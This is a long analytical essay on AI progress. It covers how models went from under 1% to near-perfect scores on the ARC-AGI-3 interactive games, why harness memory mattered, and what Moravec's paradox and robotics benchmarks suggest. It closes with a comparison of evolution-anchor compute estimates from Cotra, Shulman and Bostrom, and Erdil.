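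- *Goal-setting*: guessing that the picture in the corner is a target.
- *Planning and execution*: finding a sequence of turns and dips that reproduces it, and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

The third ability, called "goal-setting", is better described as goal inference. The prompt in the technical paper begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", so the model is given a goal and must work out what winning consists of. This is harder than following an instruction, but it doesn't require the model to set its own goal in the strong sense.

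The foundation tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco, who came for 90-minute sessions and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed on first sight. On this basis, it announced that humans score 100%.

That figure means that every game had at least one solver. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. People completed cd82 in eight of 11 attempts, but two other games had only two solvers each. Across all 25 games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In *momom2's Shortform*, a critic of the test estimated from the published graphs that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. Both numbers are rough guides, because unfinished games still earn some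 credit, but an ordinary person would clearly not score 100%.

### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, which serves as a measure of experience. At launch, the score for a completed level was

S = (h / a)²

with a maximum of 1. Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the level scores (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that needs 20 actions scores 25%. Squaring the ratio punishes a system that tries everything until something works. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

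Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first level, in three times the baseline number of actions, therefore earns (1/3)² × 1/15, or about 0.7%. A model that scores below 1% may still understand something about the game.

Scores were originally measured against the second-best person on each level. On at least one level, however, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution. One lucky person could therefore set a standard that skill alone could not match. By 20 April the foundation had switched to the median of the people who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for a single level to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level could make up for a mistake on another. Together, the changes added only about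 half a percentage point to scores, too little to explain what happened next.

### From below 1% to a pass

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 recordings of their play. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another released or applied paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan for copying the picture. GPT-5.5 took the same game for one about sand or flooding. The models often mistook unfamiliar games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout and then wasted moves following rules that didn't apply.

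Success could also mislead the models. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was wrong, but the level could be completed despite it. Opus kept the same theory in the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, and got stuck. These failures resemble the ones sceptics describe, because the models had picked up local patterns without finding the rule behind them.

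The failures did not last long. The table gives scores on games the foundation keeps private. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the other harness preserves a model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
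| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The decisive result came from GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the typical participant's performance. The foundation found that once the best models understand a game, they play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games.

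Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games. A model that can find a rule in finished examples evidently can't always discover one by acting.

### Memory or reasoning

Astra's two scores come from the same weights, so the 37-point gap must come from the harness. The standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after every action and carries forward only its visible reply. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

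Astra's results at different reasoning-effort settings help separate the effects of memory and reasoning. In the standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including "none". Extra reasoning helped much only when the model kept losing its earlier reasoning, presumably because it had to work the game out again from its notes. The standard run also cost more, at $26,098 compared with $18,817 for the best run in the adapter.

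One of the standard results fits this explanation. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be because a model with hidden reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. That is a guess, but it would be strange for a little thinking to be worse than none if reasoning were the bottleneck.

OpenAI had found the same problem in an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82 once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. No leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. So at least some of the low scores before September reflected poor memory between moves, and were weaker evidence against abstract reasoning than they seemed.

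It is less obvious which harness is fairer. The foundation believes that a future general intelligence should manage in the standard one, which gives every model the same simple interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol earned in the standard harness. The like-for-like figure is 62.7%, which is clearly the right one to use when comparing models. But the people in San Francisco remembered the game between moves, so the adapter is the better basis for comparing Astra with them. Nobody has tested how well people would do from notes alone.

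A more serious objection is that a harness can contain its human designers' solution. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. One harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. The designers had evidently supplied strategies that suited only some games. This objection doesn't apply to Astra's result, because keeping a model's own reasoning doesn't supply it with a strategy.

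### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes are the best evidence of how it understood the games. In one game with extending arms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, named after their colours. Other notes recorded which point on the screen operated which control, or the player's position, direction and whether it was carrying anything. Nobody had given Astra this notation. It had reduced a picture of 4,096 coloured cells to a few objects, their states and the operations that change them, and the notes were good enough to play from.

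In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is very close to the planning with a world model that Yann LeCun says language models lack. Astra wrote the world model as a program instead of having one built into its design. The human participants had no code or scratch pad, so the test can't be used to compare Astra's efficiency with theirs.

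The notes also bear on Richard Sutton's complaint about frozen weights. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an openly available model to build an agent that tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest without training any weights on the test games. The agent learned to play unfamiliar games from experience and kept what it had learned in its files, though Sutton could still say that the network itself had learned nothing.

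### How much the result proves

ARC-AGI-3 required models to infer a goal and find abstract rules at the same time, in games they had not seen. The best models now do this more efficiently than most people. The benchmark was presented as a measure of what AI still lacked, and anyone who agreed with that in March has to accept that the best models have since acquired much of what was missing.

The models may have practised. Developers could not train on the answers to the private games, but they could train on thousands of invented games in the same style. Anthropic did not explain the jump in Opus 5's score, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Astra level with its predecessor on a broad index of ability, where a general leap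 in intelligence should have produced a higher score. But the designers rejected games that were too similar to each other, so practice would have had to teach something fairly general about exploring an unfamiliar game, an advantage that people who have played a lot of video games also have.

Under Chollet's formula, practice still counts as experience, and Astra's pretraining may too. But the test measures efficiency only from the first move of a game. It also ignores computation. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

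The games are also much simpler than most of life. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, each level has a definite end, and the player knows at once when it has won. An employee asked to find out why customers are leaving gets no clear signal of success, and may discover that it was the wrong question. Epoch AI's tests were closer to this because agents had to judge their own work, and the best models fell short on them.

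OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra's release the beginning of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The foundation had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its definition requires a system to learn *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and one family of games cannot establish that.

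Chollet was among those who reviewed that assessment before publication. In the technical paper from April, he and his colleagues had argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and their answers can be checked exactly. Astra's success weakens the case for the first condition, because the designers had deliberately made knowledge of other games unhelpful. It does not affect the second, since every level of every game checks the player's answer. The foundation has now turned to what its organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test for this, in early 2027. The foundation accepts that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them, and gives the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example.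 Its remaining doubt is whether AI can come up with new ideas.

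## What the order and pace of evolution suggest about difficulty

AI systems learned to prove theorems and master unfamiliar games before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. The roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks argued decades ago that we should expect roughly this order, because reasoning evolved in a very short time, after bodies and senses had been evolving for a very long time.

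The dates below are rounded, and the oldest are uncertain by tens or even hundreds of millions of years.

| Stage | First appeared (years ago) | Time until the next stage (years) | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 3.5 billion | 2.9 billion | 83% |
| Nervous systems | 600 million | 80 million | 2.3% |
| Vertebrates | 520 million | 295 million | 8.4% |
| Mammals | 225 million | 200 million | 5.7% |
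| Apes | 25 million | 22.5 million | 0.6% |
| The human genus, *Homo* | 2.5 million | 2.2 million | 0.06% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 295,000 | 0.008% |
| Writing | 5,000 | (to the present) | 0.0001% |

The human genus has existed for 2.5 million of the 3.5 billion years that life has, or about 0.07% of the time. If the history of life were a single day, the first humans would appear about a minute before midnight, and writing in the last eighth of a second.

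### Brooks, Moravec and the squirrel

Brooks drew his conclusion from a timeline like this one in "Intelligence without representation" (1991):

1. Evolution needed some three billion years to produce animals that move around in a changing world, sense it well enough and stay alive.
2. It then needed only about 18 million years, by his dates, to get from the great apes to language and reasoning.
3. Evolution spends longer on what is harder.
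4. So perceiving and acting are the hard part of intelligence, and reasoning is "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

His practical advice was to start with simple robots that cope with the real world and to add abilities to them layer by layer.

In *Mind Children* (1988), which Narayanan (2026) quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He thought this was because the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, which makes people so good at seeing and moving that both seem easy. He called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which seems hard only because we have not yet mastered it.

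Brooks took evolutionary time as a sign of how hard an ability was to find, while Moravec took it as a sign of how far evolution had refined the ability. A machine might need to achieve the ability without matching that refinement. For example, a dishwasher cleans plates without anything like a human hand.

Brooks and Moravec also disagree about what a machine needs before it can reason. Brooks wrote that reasoning is simple "once" a system can perceive and act, but Moravec thought computers were reasoning fairly well without either ability.

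Richard Sutton's view is closer to Brooks's. When Patel said that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, and that we want to explain this difference, Sutton replied that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence. Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely takes too many steps for anyone to reason out alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted the account but called culture "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

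Both could be right, because a small change to an ape can have enormous effects. But the systems that produced the 2026 proofs cannot climb a tree or find a buried nut, which weakens the view that a squirrel's abilities have to come before abstract reasoning. If reasoning needs a foundation, these systems must have got theirs some other way, perhaps from human text, which is the subject of *What evolution stored in the genome and what a model takes from human text*.

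### Why elapsed time is a poor measure

The first row of the table is a problem for Brooks, because 83% of evolutionary time passed before there were any nervous systems. If time measures difficulty, then the hardest part of building an intelligent machine should be the chemistry of the cell, which engineers can skip. Bacteria do sense chemicals and swim towards food, as Brooks could reply, but much of what evolved in those years was metabolism and the internal machinery of complex cells. If we count only from the first nervous systems, the human genus accounts for 0.4% of the time, which is still small but about six times its original share.

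Years are also the wrong unit. Natural selection works by generations, and its speed depends on how much a trait helps. In a standard approximation from population genetics, a helpful variant that survives its first few generations takes about this many years to spread through a population:

t = G × 2 ln(N) / s

G is the length of a generation in years, N is the population size, and s is the variant's advantage (0.01 means its carriers leave 1% more offspring). With 10,000 individuals and an advantage of 1%, the variant needs about 1,840 generations. That is 46,000 years for humans, at 25 years a generation, and about 70 years for fruit flies, at two weeks a generation. If the advantage is only 0.1%, the human figure rises to 460,000 years. None of these differences depends on how complex the trait is.

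Counting generations instead of years strengthens Brooks's argument, because it shows that the changes in our own lineage took relatively few rounds of selection. The human genus has had about 100,000 generations. If our earlier animal ancestors bred once a year on average, which is only a rough guess, there have been around 600 million generations since the first nervous systems. The human genus then accounts for less than 0.02% of the generations, compared with 0.4% of the years.

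Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for Epoch AI, argues that an ability will be hard for AI to match if it is old and if better performance at it greatly benefited the animal. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil attributes this to weak selection, since a good communicator gains little in a species where everyone else communicates badly. Evolution therefore hardly improved the skill until human culture took off. General reasoning, at least the part that separates us from chimpanzees, is too recent for evolution to have refined it much.

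Reasoning may also have come late because it required a brain that used a lot of energy. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. For most animals, a bigger brain would not have brought in enough extra food to meet its own energy needs, however easy it was to grow. Some changes also had to wait for others. For example, an ape gains less from working out how to make a tool if it cannot free its hands. Conditions on Earth may have caused delays too, which *Whether the evolution of intelligence was a matter of luck* covers.

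The biggest gap in the inference is that Brooks looked back along the one lineage that developed writing. Chimpanzees descend from the same early apes as we do and have had just as long to evolve since then. Squirrels perceive and act superbly but have shown no sign of abstract reasoning like algebra. If reasoning is simple once an animal can perceive and act, it is odd that so few animals developed it. It may have been easy to evolve but seldom useful enough on balance for natural selection to favor it. Or it may have been unlikely, and we notice how quickly it came only because it happened to us. Both explanations fit the timeline, so the late and quick arrival of abstract thought does not by itself show that it was easy to add.

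### How the prediction has held up

Erdil's essay is a useful test because he published his predictions in December 2024, well before the results of 2026. He expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill and much of high-level management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate.

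He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the wider the gap between the typical person and the best at a task, after equal training, the sooner AI should take it over. People differ little in abilities that evolution has heavily refined, and we mistake this uniformity for easiness. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. He warned that this gap was only one signal among many.

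He was right about mathematics and programming. Robots have improved quickly too, but from a low base. For the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, Stanford set 100 household tasks in simulated homes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and supplied 20,000 recordings (1,950 hours) of people doing the tasks by operating the robot remotely. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the system that came second, which completed 41.2% of its attempts on the private test. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4% over 1,000 attempts on the public test. In a different set of simulated kitchens, the best method compared in *CheckVLA* (2026) averaged 36.1%.

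These are simulations, and real homes are messier. But the recordings show that a person can do the tasks with the same simulated body, so the robots need better control rather than better arms.

The most informative entry, described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), came ninth. It was a single network trained to turn camera images into movements, and it scored 0.392 out of 1, with partial credit for each goal condition met. On the 50 tasks that were also in the 2025 contest, it scored 0.371, compared with 0.260 for the same team's winning entry that year. The team reviewed its failures on ten of these tasks by hand. Attempts that failed because the robot did things in the wrong order fell by about half, from 13 to under seven. Failures of dexterity, mostly fumbled attempts to pick things up or put them down, stayed at around 30. Moravec would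 have predicted this pattern, although dexterity failures stayed high partly because more attempts now last long enough to reach the difficult grasps.

For 14 tasks on which its network was weak, the team gave control to GPT-6 Astra, the language model that had mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra averaged 0.639 on these, against 0.108 for the network. The comparison favors Astra, because the team chose tasks on which Astra had done better in trials or the network had scored about zero. Astra also had a lot of help. It named a target, such as a position for the gripper, and a conventional controller worked out the joint movements. The simulation paused while Astra chose its next action, and a typical attempt took about 17 times as long as the simulated events. Even so, Astra often failed at pouring and other quick movements.

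Brooks would not have expected a system trained mainly on text to outdo one trained on movements. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar result on five of the BEHAVIOR tasks. A language model that chose among learned skills completed 37 of 100 attempts, while a single network that did everything completed 7. Adding a planner seems to be the easier part of building a household robot.

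Vision is the other old ability on the list. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols.

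Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives a good example of such a mistake. A photograph shows a long library shelf, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would, because the shelf has gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered three times that there was too little space.

### A paradox made of chosen examples

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that Moravec's paradox needs explaining. In January 2026 he objected that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers mostly study tasks where people and machines differ. Nobody writes papers about the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and researchers mostly avoid the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script.

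Suppose there are 400 tasks: 100 easy for both people and machines, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people, and 100 easy only for machines. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. But if researchers discuss only the 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task they discuss will be easy for one and hard for the other, and Moravec's paradox will look like a general rule. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, an earlier essay, similarly argues that human and machine difficulty aren't closely aligned, but aren't opposites either.

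The visual tests are open to this objection. Kelly and colleagues began with embarrassing mistakes that people had shared on social media. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and only if failing it would look absurd for such a capable system. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes its 2,876 visual questions as "human-easy by construction and model-hard by evaluation". Tests like these are good at finding real weaknesses, but they can't show that whatever is easy for people tends to be hard for AI, because their designers selected questions with that combination. The figure of 73% also depends on how many of the questions were visual.

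The objection is weaker against Erdil, who named his tasks in advance, and against the BEHAVIOR results, because Stanford's list covers ordinary chores. It also doesn't rule out Moravec's explanation for the tasks on which people and machines do differ.

Narayanan disputes that explanation separately. Moravec's examples of successful reasoning were programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which planned how to stack blocks but were useless outside such tidy settings. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without the older abilities it builds on. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind that breakthrough existed when Moravec was writing, and the missing step was running them on graphics processors.

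Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, which is now hard to maintain about mathematics. The library shelf example also shows that recognising objects was only part of seeing. Narayanan's alternative explanation, that a lack of verifiers may be what limits AI reasoning, has held up better. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which ones it won. Lean can check mathematical proofs and tests can check code, but nobody can tell a machine instantly and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good.

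### Telling the explanations apart

The evolutionary explanation and the one based on data and checking make the same predictions about the most famous cases. Proof and programming are recent in evolution, and they also have huge amounts of text and automatic checks. Handling objects is ancient, and recordings of it are scarce. The 1,950 hours that Stanford supplied are about equal to the time a baby spends awake in its first seven months. To tell the explanations apart, we need tasks for which they make different predictions.

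| | Plenty of data or automatic checks | Little of either |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent in evolution** | Proofs, programs with tests: AI is strong | Judging what a research result means, designing useful tests: AI is weaker |
| **Old in evolution** | Recognising faces and common objects: AI is strong | Handling objects in a kitchen: AI is weaker |

In this table, the column matters more than the row for how well AI performs. Research judgment is at least as recent as algebra, so on the evolutionary account it should be easy for AI. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests useful, and at Epoch AI no model met the standard for employees. Face recognition is old and was surely valuable to our ancestors, yet software does it very well.

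Four examples picked to fill four boxes prove little, of course, and Narayanan's objection applies to them as much as to Moravec's. A fair test would draw tasks at random, for example from an official catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and fit something like this:

AI performance = a + b × age + c × data + d × checking

Here age is how long ago the ability evolved, data is how much relevant training material exists, and checking is how easily a computer can tell success from failure. Biologists would have to rate the ages without knowing how AI had performed. If b is still clearly below zero once the model includes data and checking, evolution's timeline adds information that those two don't. If b is close to zero, the timeline only seemed informative because old skills leave few written records. Erdil would probably expect both age and data to matter, since he also thinks large amounts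 of data can make up for worse algorithms.

A developer could test this more quickly with vision by generating millions of artificial scenes in which the number of steaming mugs is known exactly, training a model on them, and then asking it about new kinds of scene. If the elementary mistakes disappear, they were caused by a lack of data. Automatic checking alone is evidently not enough, because the BEHAVIOR simulator already checks every goal and robots still drop things.

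The amount of practice a system needs may be the best evidence. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra learned unfamiliar rules in fewer actions than the typical successful player. But before it could do household chores, it had to practise each one in a session whose record took up 29 to 395 megabytes, with human demonstrations to study and a simulator that could restore the scene after every mistake. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model gets five practice runs at each task with a simulated humanoid, keeps only its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes. If people and models had the same few runs with the same robot, and the models matched people at games but fell far behind at chores, neither checking nor data from the task itself could explain the difference. People would have to be relying on something they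 had before they started. Some of it would come from childhood, but some could well be inherited, since a foal can walk within hours of birth.

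## How much computation evolution used, and how AI training compares

Some forecasters have used computation to measure how much searching evolution had to do, since years are a poor measure and generations are only somewhat better. They add up the arithmetic operations needed to reproduce the activity of every nervous system since the first one, and call the total an evolution anchor. Developers measure training runs in the same unit, FLOP, so the two totals can be compared directly.

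### Cotra's 10^41 FLOP

The best-known evolution anchor comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to predict when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, software with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she made six guesses based on biology and gave each a weight.

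Three of the guesses, which together got the most weight, start from the human brain. Cotra assumed a model that performs about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for a brain. She multiplied this by the number of training examples and by the length of each one, meaning how long the model has to act before its performance can be measured. Training takes around 10^31 FLOP if that length is about a second or less, and at least 30 million times as much, around 10^38, if it is a year or more.

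The evolution anchor assumes that our training methods are only about as efficient as natural selection, and so need as much computation as all those nervous systems performed. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation, which has two factors:

total = time since the first neurons × computation per second

Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. To estimate computation per second, she reasons that the average ancestor was tiny and uses nematodes, which are very small worms, as a stand-in. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, and she assumes that each performs 10^4 FLOP/s, for a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

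Human brains add little to the total because there were fewer than ten million people before farming. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their brains together performed about a thousandth as much computation as the worms did. Even seven billion human brains perform only 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms.

Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10%. The number of worms alone is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

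### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate in the same units

Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom had asked how fast a computer would need to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at 10^25. Insects account for 10^24 of these, if every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, and the rest is an allowance for other animals. Since the computer has to get through a billion years in one, it must run a billion times faster than life:

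rate = 10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

The answer depends heavily on how detailed the simulated neurons are. Multiplying the rate by the number of seconds in a year gives a total we can compare with Cotra's.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate needed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
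| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Faithful to electrical behaviour | 1,200,000 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments in each neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. To reach 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to require only a thousandth of a FLOP/s, so they may have subtracted the same three orders of magnitude twice. The error makes little difference to their argument. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, it would take about 120 years to reach 10^34 FLOP/s, compared with about 100 years to reach 10^31.

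Cotra's 10^41 is a total and can't be compared directly with Shulman and Bostrom's 10^31 to 10^44, which is a rate. When both are expressed as totals, hers is slightly below their version that needs the least computation, and about 3,000 times smaller than their version with very simple neurons. The simple-neuron version covers a period three times as long as hers, includes about 30 times as many neurons (the best-studied nematode has only 302), and uses about 30 times as much computation per neuron.

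Insects are the main reason the neuron estimates differ. Shulman and Bostrom chose a deliberately high figure for neurons per insect, and note that most small insects may have only a few thousand. Insects add little to Cotra's total if the lower number is used, but more than the worms she counted if the higher one is.

### What the estimates leave out

Both calculations cover nervous systems but omit their environment. Sempere objects that a simulated neuron needs something to react to. A program learning Go has to track the board as well as run its network, and a rerun of evolution would similarly need an environment.

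He was unsure how detailed that environment would have to be, and suggested a range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a whole planet with a complex atmosphere. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running one Minecraft machine throughout the period would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the hardware for a global weather simulation would add about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

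But one Minecraft world could hardly hold 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own, simulating the environment would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the nervous systems, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. If the worms shared a planet the size of the Earth, doubling Cotra's figure would provide enough computation to run one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres of the planet's surface. Including the environment could make a trivial difference to the estimate or add nearly eight orders of magnitude, depending on how much of the world the worms can share.

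A blogger called Meandering Moose went further and estimated 10^60 FLOP by counting atoms. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that even this is probably too low to actually simulate molecules, because it allows only one operation per atom per second. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such a faithful simulation is necessary. They think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and they mention theorem-proving programs and simple games as examples that need little computation.

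Ege Erdil tried to avoid simulation altogether by starting from energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of outer space, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−23 joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for around 10^47 erasures. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil then reduced this number in four steps:

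- Two to three orders of magnitude, because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Four to five, because real physical systems are far less efficient than the limit.
- Two to three, because most of the energy does nothing for evolution.
- Two, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 K and the minimum rises with temperature.

That leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Taking all the low or all the high reductions gives a range of 10^43 to 10^46.

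Scott Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten), gives 10^45 as the value of Cotra's anchor. Her inputs give 10^41, so Alexander may have confused her figure with Erdil's.

Ahuja and Schmidt thought Erdil's approach was promising but still assumed too much efficiency. When they used the rate at which a human brain turns energy into computation, the estimate fell to 6 × 10^40 FLOP. With the rate for the whole human body, it was 2 × 10^40 FLOP. These results are close to Cotra's, which is mildly reassuring because the methods are so different. The agreement does not resolve Sempere's objection, however, because simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself.

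All of these estimates include computation that evolution wasted. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot use the failure of one mutation to avoid similar ones. A population can also get stuck with a design that is better than similar designs but worse than a very different one. An engineer running artificial evolution could notice this and change the settings, or give the creatures gradually harder intelligence tests.

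Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these. Reducing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by these amounts leaves 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. A modern graphics processor can perform 10^16 operations in about ten seconds, so the largest saving cannot be right for her figure. But reducing Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed estimate by 25 orders of magnitude leaves about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the computation used in a training run today. The uncertainty about savings is larger than all the disagreements about worms and neurons, and it makes the anchor almost useless for predicting a date.

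Other adjustments are harder to quantify. Jennifer Lin argued that evolution searched a much larger space of brain designs than AI researchers know how to specify, which would raise the estimate of the computation needed. Marius Hobbhahn thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that he cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3%. Allowing for luck could raise the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude.

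### An upper limit is not a forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that human researchers do not search the way evolution does, so the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much they will need. He expected progress to come from new kinds of algorithm, which nobody can predict by extrapolating from the performance of old ones. Ahuja and Schmidt recount that Alexander, in his review of the dispute, compared the method to a Victorian scientist trying to predict the first spaceship by plotting the growing size of ships and waiting for one as big as the moon.

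One reply is that computation drives the discovery of algorithms. Carl Shulman argued that researchers find the best methods for a given amount of computing fairly soon after they have it, so a lack of new ideas doesn't hold up progress for long. This supports Cotra's attempt to forecast from computing trends, but it doesn't show that the total computation evolution used is the right target.

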